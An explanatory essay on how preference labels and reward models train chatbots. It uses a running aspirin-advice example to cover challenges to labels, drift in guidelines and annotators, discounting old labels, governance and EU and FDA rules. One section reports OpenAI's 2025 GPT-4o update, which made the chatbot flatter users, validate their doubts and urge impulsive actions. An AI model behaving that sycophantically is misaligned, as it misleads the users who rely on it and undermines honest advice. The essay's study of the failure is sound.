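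A rule that overrides the reward model might give the lowest score to any answer that recommends daily aspirin without mentioning bleeding. The company could add such a rule in an afternoon, but a policy in training may learn wordings that the rule misses.

None of these remedies corrects a chatbot that was already trained on the old scores. OpenAI's models, for instance, kept mentioning goblins after the reward that had encouraged this was gone. The aspirin company would have to retrain its chatbot with the corrected reward model or filter its answers. A corrected reward model takes effect at once only if the company also uses it to choose between answers before users see them.

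### The Participation Ledger

A challenger also needs to know whether the company acted on the challenge and whether the correction survived later updates. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (Mushkani, 2026) proposes a "Participation Ledger" for this purpose, a machine-readable log that connects what people contribute to an AI system with the changes that follow.

Each contribution, whether a preference label or a report of harm, has an entry with an identifier, a date and the contributor's role. The entry also records consent, privacy limits, payment and permitted uses. For example, a contributor might let developers use a label in testing but not in training. When developers change a dataset, model or policy, they link the change to the contributions that prompted it and to a test that anyone with access can rerun on later versions.

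In Mushkani's worked example, people at a planning workshop notice that an image generator leaves wheelchair-accessible paths out of pictures of a waterfront. The developers change the prompt template and add a test with fixed prompts and a scoring guide written by participants. The first version passes the test, but a later one fails. A community representative, or steward, issues a "capability voucher", which pauses image generation until the developers fix the fault and the test passes again. The people who contributed the test receive a credit, which the organisation can convert into payment.

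The aspirin complaint could go through the same steps. The company would log the user's report, turn it into a set of test questions about aspirin, link any relabelling or retraining to the report, and rerun the questions on each new version. A physicians' panel might hold the voucher. But the voucher works only if the organisation using the system has agreed to honour it, through its release controls or its supplier contracts.

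The links record what developers say they changed in response to a contribution, so they don't prove that the contribution caused a change in behaviour. Developers could also leave out inconvenient contributions. Mushkani suggests having stewards co-sign changes and using hashes to expose later edits to the log.

The proposal is based on documents from four urban planning projects and a check that sample entries fit the data format. Nobody has yet tested the ledger in a working public service. The documents show a need for it, because only one project stated its payment terms and none fully recorded which contributions led to which changes.

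### Pressure, cost and finality

Organised groups could use challenges to push a reward model toward their own preferences, even if every challenge they bring is valid. Suppose, in an invented example, that annotators cast 600 votes for one kind of answer and 400 for another, and a tenth of the votes on each side are invalid. A group that challenges only the 60 invalid votes on the larger side reduces that side's share from 60% to 57.4%. If the company responds by checking all 1,000 votes and removing every invalid one, the share stays at 60%. A successful challenge to one label should therefore lead to the same check on every label it could apply to.

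False votes are a more direct threat. Huang and colleagues cite research showing that a few hundred rigged votes, out of about 1.7 million, were enough to change Chatbot Arena's top rankings. A company that accepts challenges from the public would need to verify who submits them and limit how many each person can submit. Reweighting may help with bad labels that get through. When Driss and colleagues mixed suspected bot votes into their training data, learned weights restored the reward model's performance in almost all cases.

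Retraining after every successful challenge would be expensive, so the company can correct the file at once and retrain when enough corrections have accumulated, or sooner if one affects safety. For a pair with several labels, simple arithmetic gives a first idea of whether a correction could reverse the verdict. Influence estimates take more computation, but much of the work is reusable. For 100,000 pairs, Min and colleagues needed 11.1 hours to prepare the data and then 92 seconds to calculate the scores. But saving a little money is a poor reason to refuse a hearing, since a disqualified annotator may have labelled thousands of other pairs.

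If anyone can reopen any label at any time, auditors and developers never have a settled version to work with. The company could set a deadline for challenging labels after each release, with exceptions for fraud and new evidence, and publish its reasons for each decision. But a deadline makes little sense when medical advice has changed since the annotators did their work, because nobody could have raised that objection in time. Challengers also need settled decisions, because retraining can undo a correction they have already won. Rerunning the ledger's tests on every version would spare them from proving the same fault twice.

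## When the standard behind the labels changes

In April 2022, the US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF), a panel that issues graded recommendations on preventive care, replaced its 2016 advice on daily aspirin. The better answer for a healthy 65-year-old changed from A to B. Labels from before and after that date can contradict each other even if every annotator worked carefully, so a company that holds both has to decide what it can still use the old ones for.

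### The aspirin advice in 2016 and 2022

The USPSTF's *Aspirin Use to Prevent Cardiovascular Disease and Colorectal Cancer* (2016) made starting aspirin an individual decision for people aged 60 to 69 with at least a 10% ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. Answer A, that a low dose can be worth starting depending on the person's risks, fits that advice well. The replacement, the USPSTF's *Aspirin Use to Prevent Cardiovascular Disease* (2022), recommends against starting at 60 or older, which is answer B.

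| Who is asking | Advice in 2016 | Advice in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 45, not taking aspirin | Not enough evidence | Individual decision |
| Aged 55, not taking aspirin | Start | Individual decision |
| Aged 65, not taking aspirin | Individual decision | Don't start |
| Aged 72, not taking aspirin | Not enough evidence | Don't start |
| Aged 65, already taking aspirin | Continue, unless new risks of bleeding appear | Benefit continues but shrinks with age; consider stopping at about 75 |

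*For people with a ten-year risk of at least 10%, no cardiovascular disease and no raised risk of bleeding. The 2016 advice to start also assumed a life expectancy of at least ten years and a willingness to take aspirin for that long.*

The revision reversed some answers but barely changed others. A 65-year-old who already takes aspirin and asks whether to stop should get much the same advice as before, so a company that deleted every label mentioning aspirin would lose good labels.

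The evidence about aspirin changed after 2016, though the drug itself presumably works as it did then. In 2016 the panel counted a lower risk of colorectal cancer among aspirin's benefits. By 2022 it judged the evidence for that benefit inadequate, because of a new trial and longer follow-up of an old one. In the pooled trials, low doses cut the odds of a nonfatal heart attack by 12% and raised the odds of major gastrointestinal bleeding by 58%. In the panel's model, the net effect on years of life, weighted by health, ranged from slightly negative to slightly positive for people starting aspirin in their sixties.

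The panel published a draft for comment in October 2021, six months before the final version, so a careful annotator working in January 2022 could have followed either the old standard or the draft.

### Five changes that can look the same

Suppose 90% of a company's early labels on pairs like the aspirin one favour the answer that fits the 2016 advice, but only 10% of its later labels do (these numbers are invented). At least five events could have caused the drop.

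| What happened | Example | What it does to the old labels |
|---|---|---|
| The rule changed | The USPSTF replaced its advice | They are out of date |
| The old labels were always wrong | Annotators in 2019 preferred "everyone should start at 65", which the 2016 advice never recommended | They are false |
| The facts changed | A safer drug than aspirin comes on the market | They are out of date |
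| The annotators changed | The company replaces heart specialists with stomach specialists | They remain true reports of what the earlier group judged |
| The annotators' criteria changed | After reading 50 answers, annotators begin to expect a mention of bleeding | They are true reports of a first impression, but may fail the criteria the annotators settled on |

*Inferred from the aspirin case. Only the first example is real.*

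*Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) treats a fact, such as who holds an office, as a series of answers that are each correct between two dates. This gives a way to separate false labels from out-of-date ones. For example, "answer A fits current advice better than answer B" was correct from April 2016 until April 2022. A label is out of date if it was correct only during an earlier period, and false if it was never correct. The company should mark a false label as an error. An out-of-date label is still an accurate record, so the company should give it an end date and stop training on it as if it were current.

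Whether a revision makes an old label false or only out of date depends on what the company asked its annotators. Under the aspirin guideline, annotators choose the answer that better fits current clinical advice, so a vote for A in 2019 was right. If the company had instead asked which answer was better for the patient, the same vote would have been a claim about aspirin's effects. If the 2022 panel is right about those effects, some of those votes would have been wrong from the start, though it would be unfair to blame the annotators.

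A change of annotators matters differently in each role Coyne describes. If annotators extend the company's own judgment, new ones should label much as the old ones did, and a sudden shift in the labels suggests that somebody has misunderstood the instructions. If annotators represent a community, a shift may accurately reflect a change in the community, or it may only mean that the company recruited from a different part of it.

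A change in annotators' own criteria is the easiest to miss, because the written guideline and the people stay the same. Shankar and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, call this criteria drift. They watched nine developers grade a language model's attempts to pick out named entities from tweets, while a tool turned the developers' criteria into automatic checks. Five wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two at first failed any output that contained something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often this happened, they wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns.

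Participants needed criteria to grade outputs, but they had to start grading to discover those criteria. One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output they didn't think was bad, to stay consistent with their earlier grades. Such a label looks reliable because it is consistent with the others, but it doesn't reflect the person's opinion.

A study of nine people in short sessions can't establish how common the problem is among paid annotators. But Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have prevented it, because people's criteria depended on the outputs they happened to see. If so, criteria may drift again with each new chatbot, since it produces kinds of answers nobody has judged before. A company could let annotators practise on a sample before their labels count, then have them regrade their early work.

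### Marking old scripts again

Exam boards have a similar problem, which they call rater drift: markers become stricter or more lenient over time. They can measure it by mixing scripts from an earlier year into the current batch without telling the markers. Suppose the average mark falls from 62 last year to 60 this year, and that last year's scripts, marked again now, average 58. The markers have become four marks stricter. This year's candidates would have averaged about 64 under last year's marking, so they did better than their predecessors, although the published average fell. (These numbers are invented.)

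The aspirin company can do the same with old pairs of answers, changing one thing at a time.

| Who judges the old pairs | Guideline | Share choosing the answer that fits the 2016 advice | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original annotators, at the time | Old | 90% | |
| Original annotators, now | Old | 88% | −2 points |
| New annotators, now | Old | 80% | −8 points |
| New annotators, now | New | 10% | −70 points |

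*Invented example.*

Here the new guideline accounts for 70 points of the 80-point fall, the change of annotators for eight, and drift within the original group for two. Without the middle rows, the company might have attributed the whole fall to the guideline.

The method works less well for medicine than for exams. A marker can apply last year's marking scheme to last year's paper, but a physician who knows the 2022 advice may find it hard to judge as if she didn't. That knowledge could explain some of the fall in the middle rows. The split can also depend on the order of the steps, if new annotators respond to the new guideline more strongly than the original ones would.

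If the whole group misreads the 2016 advice in the same way, rescoring can't reveal the error, and neither can other repeat tests. Someone has to compare the labels with the text of the advice in force at the time.

### What happens when a company pools old and new labels

Suppose the company keeps 1,000 old labels, of which 900 favour answer A, and adds n new ones, of which 90% favour answer B. The share of all labels that favours B is

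(100 + 0.9n) / (1,000 + n).

This reaches 50% when n is 1,000 and 80% when n is 7,000. It never quite reaches the 90% that current annotators would give.

| New labels added | Share of labels for B | Fitted gap in favour of B | Share of B in the chatbot's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | −2.20 | almost none |
| 500 | 37% | −0.55 | 0.4% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 1,500 | 58% | 0.32 | 96% |
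| 3,000 | 70% | 0.85 | 99.98% |
| 7,000 | 80% | 1.39 | 99.9999% |

*Invented example. The last column is the optimal policy's share when β is 0.1 and the reference model favours neither answer.*

The chatbot's advice changes abruptly, even though the reward model changes gradually. With 500 new labels, more than a third of the file supports the new advice, yet almost every user still gets the old advice. Staff who watched only the chatbot would see no progress for a long time and then a sudden reversal. The reversal comes later if the reference model learned mostly from older text and gives B only 10% of the time. In that case, with 1,500 new labels, the chatbot gives B about 74% of the time instead of 96%.

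Dropping the old labels greatly reduces the number of new ones needed. With as few as 100 new labels on their own, the estimated share would be about 90%, with a margin of error of roughly six points. That is closer to current opinion than the estimate from 7,000 new labels pooled with the old ones. But dropping the old labels also discards everything else they contained, such as evidence that people prefer a clear answer to a muddled one.

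Relabelling the 1,000 old pairs takes as many judgments as reaching the tie, and brings the share to 90% instead of 50%. It keeps the old prompts and answers, which may be a drawback. If an older chatbot wrote both answers and both fit the 2016 advice, annotators can only choose the less outdated one, so somebody has to write a better answer.

It makes sense to relabel only the pairs that the revision affects, if the company can find them. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) describes a filter for factual questions whose answers change with time. A language model classifies each question three times, and the filter uses the majority answer. With the best settings tried, it was 90% accurate and caught every time-sensitive question, so its errors were all false alarms, which waste some of the reviewers' time but leave no outdated question unchecked. A medical dataset would need its own test, because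 a guideline can change on a point that sounds timeless.

### Discounting labels by age

A company can also keep its old labels and give them less weight. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, multiply the Bradley–Terry loss on each label by a discount:

loss = −γ^(T − t − 1) × ln sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

T is the present time step, t is the step at which the annotator made the label, and γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. The closer γ is to 1, the more slowly old labels lose weight. If a step lasts a month and γ is 0.95, a label 60 months older than the newest one has a weight of 0.95^60, or about 0.046. The 1,000 old aspirin labels would then count as 46, so 46 new labels would be enough to reach a tie and about 320 would be enough to reach 80%.

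Son and colleagues tested the idea by applying the discount to direct preference optimisation. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on preferences that they had designed to change over 100 time steps. In one test, an existing reward model supplied the early labels and a different one supplied the rest. When the two disagreed on nearly every pair and the switch came late, discounting improved accuracy on current preferences by up to 20%. When they disagreed on 70% of pairs or fewer, discounting made little difference. In another test, opinions moved gradually from those of Americans to those of people in Germany, Japan or Brazil. Accuracy was above 60% with discounting and about 55% with ordinary training.

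Discounting did no harm when preferences stayed the same. In a simpler simulation, discarding all labels older than a cut-off eventually worked about as well but took more training steps.

No real person changed their mind in any of these tests. For one dataset, the researchers used the date of the switch to set γ. A company would know that date for a published guideline but not for a slow change in taste. Their mathematical guarantee, a bound on the error, assumes a known limit on how much preferences can move in total. Halving that bound takes 16 times as many labels, compared with four times for standard methods that assume fixed preferences.

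Discounting labels by age suits gradual drift, such as changing tastes in tone, but it works poorly when a guideline is revised. A label that the 2022 revision reversed keeps almost its full weight if it was made the day before, while a five-year-old label about a sprained ankle loses 95% of its weight even though nothing relevant to it has changed. For a revised rule, the company can use the guideline version stored with each row to remove only the labels that the revision reversed.

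Another option is to give the reward model the guideline version, g, as part of its input:

P(A preferred to B under g) = sigmoid(r(A, g) − r(B, g)).

The old labels could then stay in training without contradicting the new ones. They would teach the model what the old guideline implied, as well as anything the two guidelines have in common. Son and colleagues tried something similar by adding the time step to the prompt, and it didn't help much. But a bare number is a weak clue, and their test questions came from step 101, which never appeared in training. A guideline's name would appear with every label made under it, and its full text would describe what had changed, though a model may not act on that text.

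### Moving the standard into a rubric

A company that scores answers with a rubric can update the written standard without retraining anything. When the aspirin advice changed, it could have replaced "explains that the decision depends on individual risk" with "advises against starting at 60 or older". For higher-risk medical uses, *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) recommends a related method, in which software looks up current guidelines and gives them to the judge with each answer.

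A language model that relies on memory needs help to apply current guidelines. In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) wrote 721 multiple-choice questions from real revisions to medical guidelines. GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 70.7% of the time and the outdated one 15.1%. Accuracy fell gradually as the guidelines became more recent, with no sharp drop at a model's training cut-off. A company therefore can't assume that a model used as a judge knows every guideline issued before its cut-off.

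A judge may not use the right answer even when it is given one. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) asked 13 language models to mark answers against a reference, then swapped the reference for a different answer. A judge that followed instructions should have accepted answers that matched the new reference. On science questions with randomly chosen replacements, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, mainly because such judges rejected answers that matched the reference they were given. When the replacements were wrong but plausible, its accuracy fell less, to 77.1%.

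The judges accepted a new reference less often for stable, well-known facts than for facts that change quickly. This is a problem for medicine, where the reversal of long-standing advice may matter most. Stronger instructions helped GPT-4o somewhat. Asking it to reason step by step helped with plausible replacements but hurt with random ones.

GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 percentage points in any of the tests, so the problem is much smaller in at least one stronger model. The replacement answers were also false, unlike those in a real guideline revision, and some resistance to false references can be useful in a judge. Lee and colleagues argue that a judge told to mark against a reference should do so whether or not the reference is true.

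Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, tested 14 models on 1,709 cases based on real guideline revisions. In each case, they gave the model an old recommendation and text from the updated guideline, then asked for the current recommendation. The strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised the revision in 98.0% of cases and gave a clinically correct answer in 91.6%, but included everything that had changed in only 77.9%. Some omissions are minor. Two clinicians reviewed 300 answers from a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, and found 144 incomplete, but only 61 of those were clinically wrong.

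Qwen3-4B kept outdated content in 10.7% of cases where a recommendation had become stronger, weaker or less certain, compared with 3.0% where the guideline had simply gained a new recommendation. The risk was also higher when the group of eligible patients had changed. The aspirin revision made both kinds of change, altering the grades and the age ranges. Telling the model to prioritize the new text lowered the overall rate of outdated content from 5.9% to 4.3% but did not significantly increase the share of complete answers.

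These experiments tested models that answer questions or grade answers against a reference, so a scalar reward model might do better or worse. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) uses a measure that would be easy to adapt, the outdated-preference rate, which is the share of questions for which a language model scores the old answer above the new one. The aspirin company could collect 200 questions whose answers a guideline revision has reversed, write both answers in the same style, and count how often its reward model prefers the old one. Repeating the test after each retraining would show whether new labels had displaced the old standard, including any part of it that came from the base model.

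### When nobody has written the standard down

Rubrics work best when the standard fits in a list. In the study by Shankar and colleagues, every participant had a criterion against hashtags in the output. One wanted the tool to ignore "Nike" if the tweet said "#Nike", while another wanted it to keep the name and drop the symbol. The tool wrote the same check for both, which suited only one. Neither had explained the difference beforehand, and one worked it out only after grading several outputs.

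Medicine has many such unwritten standards. A doctor's note may properly include a conclusion that nobody stated during the consultation. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) warns that a judge told to treat every unsupported claim as invented will mark legitimate clinical reasoning as wrong. A longer rubric may not solve this, because *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reports that judges often apply criteria inconsistently and mistake surface features for substance.

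An unwritten standard can also change without anyone announcing it. For example, doctors may gradually come to expect plainer language about risk, with no revised guideline to show when the change happened. Labelled examples then record the standard better than a rubric does, and rescoring old pairs is one of the few ways to notice that it has changed.

### Should the old version be kept?

The USPSTF still has its 2016 advice online, marked as out of date and with its replacement named, so anyone can check what the panel recommended in 2019. A company could do the same with its old reward models, or delete them.

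The best reason to keep old guidelines, labels and reward models is that people should judge past decisions by the standard of their time. Suppose a chatbot gave answer A to a 65-year-old in 2021, following the advice then in force. The company can show why only if it has the guideline, labels and reward model from that period. A newer model would be a poor substitute for the old documents. When Guan and colleagues asked models what earlier versions of guidelines had recommended, the models' accuracy was only 25% to 54% of their accuracy on current advice.

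A chatbot's answer should be judged by the standard in force on the day the user received it. Suppose annotators preferred answer A in 2021, the standard changed in 2022, and the chatbot was still giving A in 2024. The labels accurately record what annotators preferred in 2021. Their age explains why the chatbot's advice was two years out of date, but it doesn't excuse the failure.

Old versions also carry risks. The USPSTF's web page has a warning at the top, but a replaced reward model still produces normal-looking scores. A forgotten script might load the old model by name, or a system might fall back on it when the new one fails. The mistake could go unnoticed until someone looked at the answers about aspirin.

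An archive can also slow justified change if staff treat earlier verdicts as a test that new versions must pass. A reward model that has learned the 2022 advice will score lower on frozen test pairs that still have labels from 2021. A rule like RewardPack's, which rejects any repair that breaks an earlier match, would block the update until someone corrected the ledger. Test labels therefore need end dates as much as training labels do.

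The company can block a retired version from training chatbots or choosing their answers, while still letting investigators run it. This addresses either risk better than deletion, which would destroy the evidence of what the old scores were. The company should keep the weights for at least as long as someone might complain about a chatbot trained with that version. The guideline and labels take little space and are worth keeping longer, as far as annotators' privacy allows.

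Each retired version also needs a pointer to its replacement. *Workflow as Knowledge* (Quinto, Rozzi and Zanitti, 2026) includes a "supersession-link" between replaced objects in its still untested design for storing AI workflows. For a reward model, the link should record the date, the reason and who approved the change. The reason matters because the chatbot's earlier answers remain defensible if the advice changed in April 2022, but someone should review them if the labels were wrong from the start.

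## Who decides, who checks and what the law requires

When a company replaces a reward model, somebody has to approve the change. The US Preventive Services Task Force invited comments on its new aspirin advice before adopting it, but the aspirin company could change its chatbot's advice in a week with one manager's approval, and nobody outside the company would know who had decided or why.

### The case for outside approval

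Someone who disagrees could make the following argument, which is inferred from how medicine revises its advice and is not an established position.

1. A reward model settles which answers count as good under a professional standard, at least for people who use the chatbots trained on it.
2. Professions change such standards through procedures that other people can inspect and object to.
3. A new version that changes verdicts under the standard affects those users much as a change in the standard would.
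4. The company should therefore need comparable approval before it uses such a version.

The first step holds for the aspirin company, because training can turn a seven-to-three split among annotators into the same answer for almost every user. The third step is too strong. A doctor who still told healthy 65-year-olds to start aspirin in 2024 was failing to follow the medical advice, not revising it, and the same is true of a reward model that prefers answer A today. Approval makes most sense where the standard leaves the answer open, as the 2022 advice does for a 45-year-old at raised risk of heart disease.

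| Why the verdict changed | Aspirin example | What the company needs |
|---|---|---|
| The standard changed and the new version follows it | Answer B now beats A for a healthy 65-year-old | A check against the published advice |
| The standard is clear, but the new version departs from it | Answer A beats B again in 2024 | A repair, since nobody should approve this version |
| The standard leaves the answer open | For a 45-year-old, an answer that leans towards aspirin now beats one that leans against it | Approval by people entitled to settle the question |

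A company might not notice that it has made the third kind of change. Both answers for the 45-year-old could fit the official advice, so both would pass a test of medical accuracy. But if the chatbot favors the same option with everyone who asks, the company has replaced many individual decisions with one of its own.

On tone and length, a reward model only extends the developer's own policy, which nobody else has a right to approve. But on medical content, the aspirin company has chosen to follow current clinical advice, and physicians are better placed to judge whether it does.

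Books and magazines give medical advice to large audiences without prior approval, and few people think they should need it. But readers can compare two editions of a medical textbook, and the authors' names are on the cover. The aspirin company's reward model is private, and its effects are spread across separate conversations. If the company published enough for outsiders to compare versions, the case for requiring approval in advance would be weaker.

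Regulators' tests of the finished chatbot should count most, because users are harmed by its answers and never see the reward model's scores, and because later training can spoil a chatbot whose reward model was sound. But these tests cover only the questions that somebody thought to include. Comparing the old and new reward models can show where the advice is about to change while there is still time to add questions on that subject.

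### How OpenAI released a sycophantic chatbot

In April 2025 OpenAI changed the rewards used to train GPT-4o, then the model in ChatGPT, and relied on tests of the finished model to catch any problem. The update made the chatbot sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, which cover qualities such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI assessed it separately, but OpenAI initially believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal,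 which had been holding sycophancy in check.

OpenAI has not published the signals or their weights, but an invented example shows how this can happen when the primary signal has no fault at all. A user describes a bad business plan. The primary signal scores a frank answer 0.5 above a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 1.0 above the frank one. If the primary signal has weight w and the thumbs signal has the rest,

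gap in favour of the frank answer = 0.5w − 1.0(1 − w).

At a weight of 0.8 the gap is 0.2, and at 0.6 it is −0.1. With a penalty coefficient β of 0.1 and a reference model that gives both answers equal probability, the optimal policy's share of frank answers falls from 88% to 27%. Neither network has changed, so separate version numbers for the two reward models would not show the difference. The company has to give the combination its own version number.

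Before the launch, the new model did well in OpenAI's automated evaluations, and the small group of users who compared it with the old one seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said that it "felt" slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which nobody had explicitly asked them to look for. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time but had no test for it in the release process. It launched the model on the basis of the evaluations and user tests, despite the expert testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

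| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | Completed the release |
| Sunday 27 April | Concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable, and changed the model's standing instructions that night |
| Monday 28 April | Began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours |
| Tuesday 29 April | Published a first explanation |
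| Friday 2 May | Published the longer account |

The first explanation, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. It describes thumbs ratings as one way OpenAI teaches its models to apply the Model Spec, its published standard for their behaviour. The longer account adds that such ratings can favour agreeable answers and that the Model Spec explicitly discourages sycophancy, so feedback meant to help the model follow the standard had pushed it away from it.

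OpenAI then changed its release process. It promised to treat behaviour problems, including those of personality and reliability, as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the metrics look good. It began adding sycophancy tests and planned to let some users opt in to an early trial. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations. It had said too little about this update because it expected users to notice little change.

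The episode gives some support to people who would regulate only the finished chatbot, because the missing test was one of the chatbot itself. An outside panel might also have approved the release if it had seen the same good results. But some of the people responsible for knowing the standard sensed a problem, and users' approval outweighed their concerns. OpenAI's new rule gives such people more power to stop a launch, although the decision stays inside the company.

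Flattery is also easy to see, which helped OpenAI recognise the problem two days after completing the release. Wrong advice about aspirin could go unnoticed for much longer, because users may well give a clear and reassuring answer a thumbs-up.

### Published standards and private rewards

OpenAI has published dated versions of its Model Spec since 2024. Anthropic publishes a similar document for its Claude models, called a constitution, and released a new version in January 2026. Anyone can compare versions of either document and complain about a changed rule, but the reward models behind the leading chatbots are almost never public. In April 2025, outsiders could read OpenAI's rule against sycophancy but couldn't see that the company's rewards no longer discouraged it.

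A published standard is still useful because people can hold the company to it. OpenAI called the update a mistake partly because the Model Spec discourages flattery. Without that document, it would have been easier to describe the flattery as a matter of taste. But people can't tell from the standard how the developer weighs one aim against another in training, and the update went wrong because of that weighing.

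Developers have three main reasons to keep reward models private, and they don't all apply to the same material. One is that people would game a published model. The risk depends on who gains from a high score. Workers whose pay depends on a reward model would gain a great deal from knowing which phrases it scores highly, while someone asking a chatbot about aspirin would gain nothing. A person seeking harmful answers, however, might look for ones the model fails to penalise. The most persistent gaming happens inside the company, because training a policy amounts to a long search for whatever scores well. Outsiders with the weights might find weaknesses that the chatbot has already learned to exploit.

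The risk of gaming is a better reason for keeping test questions private. If the aspirin company published all 1,000 of its frozen pairs, they would probably end up in somebody's training data, perhaps its own. It could publish a sample, keep the rest for auditors and replace some pairs each year.

Trade secrecy is a stronger argument for withholding the weights. A competitor could use a published reward model to train its own chatbot, getting much of the benefit of the labels without paying for them. But the company would give away very little by announcing that version 5 ranks answers about bleeding differently. The annotators' privacy is a reason to protect only the labels.

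| Who gets access | What they could see | Main reason for the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Version numbers and dates, the annotation guideline, changed verdicts by subject, who approved the change and why | None |
| Auditors under a confidentiality agreement | Scores for any text they submit, and the private test pairs | Gaming |
| Auditors working on the company's premises | The weights | Trade secrecy |
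| Investigators of a particular complaint | The relevant labels, under pseudonyms | Annotators' privacy |

*A possible arrangement, inferred from the reasons for secrecy. No developer is known to use it.*

The public part of this would have given outsiders enough information to question the GPT-4o update. A note such as "we added users' ratings as a reward and reduced the weight of the main signal" would have shown them what to test without revealing the signal itself to competitors.

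### What European law covers

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, does not mention reward models. It places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" AI systems and has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots. The aspirin assistant could be high-risk if it counts as a medical device that an outside body has to assess. A general chatbot that answers a question about aspirin usually wouldn't be, because the classification depends largely on what the developer intends the product for.

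| Provision | What it covers | Does it reach a reward model? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 10 | How providers of high-risk systems collect, label and combine data | Indirectly, through the preference labels |
| AI Act, Article 11 and Annex IV | Technical documentation of high-risk systems | Indirectly, as part of how the provider built the system |
| AI Act, Article 18 | Keeping that documentation for ten years | Only what the documentation says about it |
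| AI Act, Article 86 | A person's right to an explanation of certain decisions | Hardly at all |
| AI Act, Annex XI | Technical documentation of general-purpose models | Indirectly, in the account of training |
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 22 | Fully automated decisions with serious effects on a person | Only if a score decides something about somebody |

*The last column is an interpretation of the legal texts.*

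Article 10 is the most relevant article for someone investigating a label. It covers annotation, labelling, cleaning and aggregation, and it requires providers to address their assumptions about what their data is supposed to measure. A company would struggle to meet that requirement if it had never decided whether its annotators were giving medical evidence or applying the company's preferences.

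A provider might object that the preference labels trained the reward model, while the high-risk system is the chatbot. The objection looks weak, since the labels shaped the chatbot through the reward model's scores. It would be weaker still if the provider also used the reward model to choose between answers before users saw them, because the reward model would then be part of the deployed system. No court has had to decide the question, and the duties are not yet in force. In July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

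Annex IV requires the provider to document what the system is designed to optimise for, where its data came from, how it was labelled, and what the provider changed later. An accurate description of what the system optimises for would have to cover the reward model. Under Article 18, the provider must keep this documentation available to the authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market. Neither provision requires the provider to keep the reward model's weights or each annotator's choices.

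The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Annex XI requires providers to document the training methods, the main design choices and what the model is designed to optimise for. The EU's voluntary code of practice provides a form for this information, and one example in the form describes training a model on a dataset of human preferences. Providers who follow the code keep old versions of the form for ten years. But a general description is enough, and the authorities receive it on request, so the public may never see it.

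Neither right in the table would much help the user who complained about aspirin. Article 86 covers decisions about a person that an organisation makes using a system listed in Annex III. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people some protection against fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. General advice from a chatbot is unlikely to be either kind of decision, because the user still decides what to do.

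Article 22 of the GDPR could matter more to a worker whose answers a reward model scores. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. By the same reasoning, a platform that lets a reward model's scores determine who gets paid might have to offer human review and a chance to contest the result. The GDPR also covers the annotators' labels. In 2017 the court held that a candidate's written exam answers are personal data, and a label linked to a particular annotator seems similar.

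American state law on powerful models has mostly addressed other dangers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and how they use outside assessors. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, which would exclude bad aspirin advice spread over thousands of separate conversations.

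### Approving changes before they happen

Approval also takes time, which may be the most practical objection to it. Suppose 1,000 people a day ask the assistant whether to start aspirin, and an outside panel needs 90 days to approve a corrected reward model (both numbers are invented). The assistant would give 90,000 more outdated answers during the review.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, can avoid this delay. Manufacturers normally need new authorisation for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, US law has let the FDA approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without applying again for each one.

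FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out what a plan for an AI device should contain. The recommendations are not binding, though the law behind them is. The agency reissued the guidance in August 2025, and FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) keeps the same three parts:

- a description of each planned change, which should be specific enough to test
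- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing the update, with the pass marks fixed beforehand
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined with the others.

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that sounds an alarm when a hospital patient becomes unstable. The plan allows the manufacturer to retrain it to give fewer false alarms, provided that it still detects nearly as many real emergencies as the original. In one scenario, the retrained model meets both conditions, and the manufacturer can release it. In another, the manufacturer finds that the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins. The plan did not cover prediction, so the manufacturer has to apply again before claiming that the model can do this.

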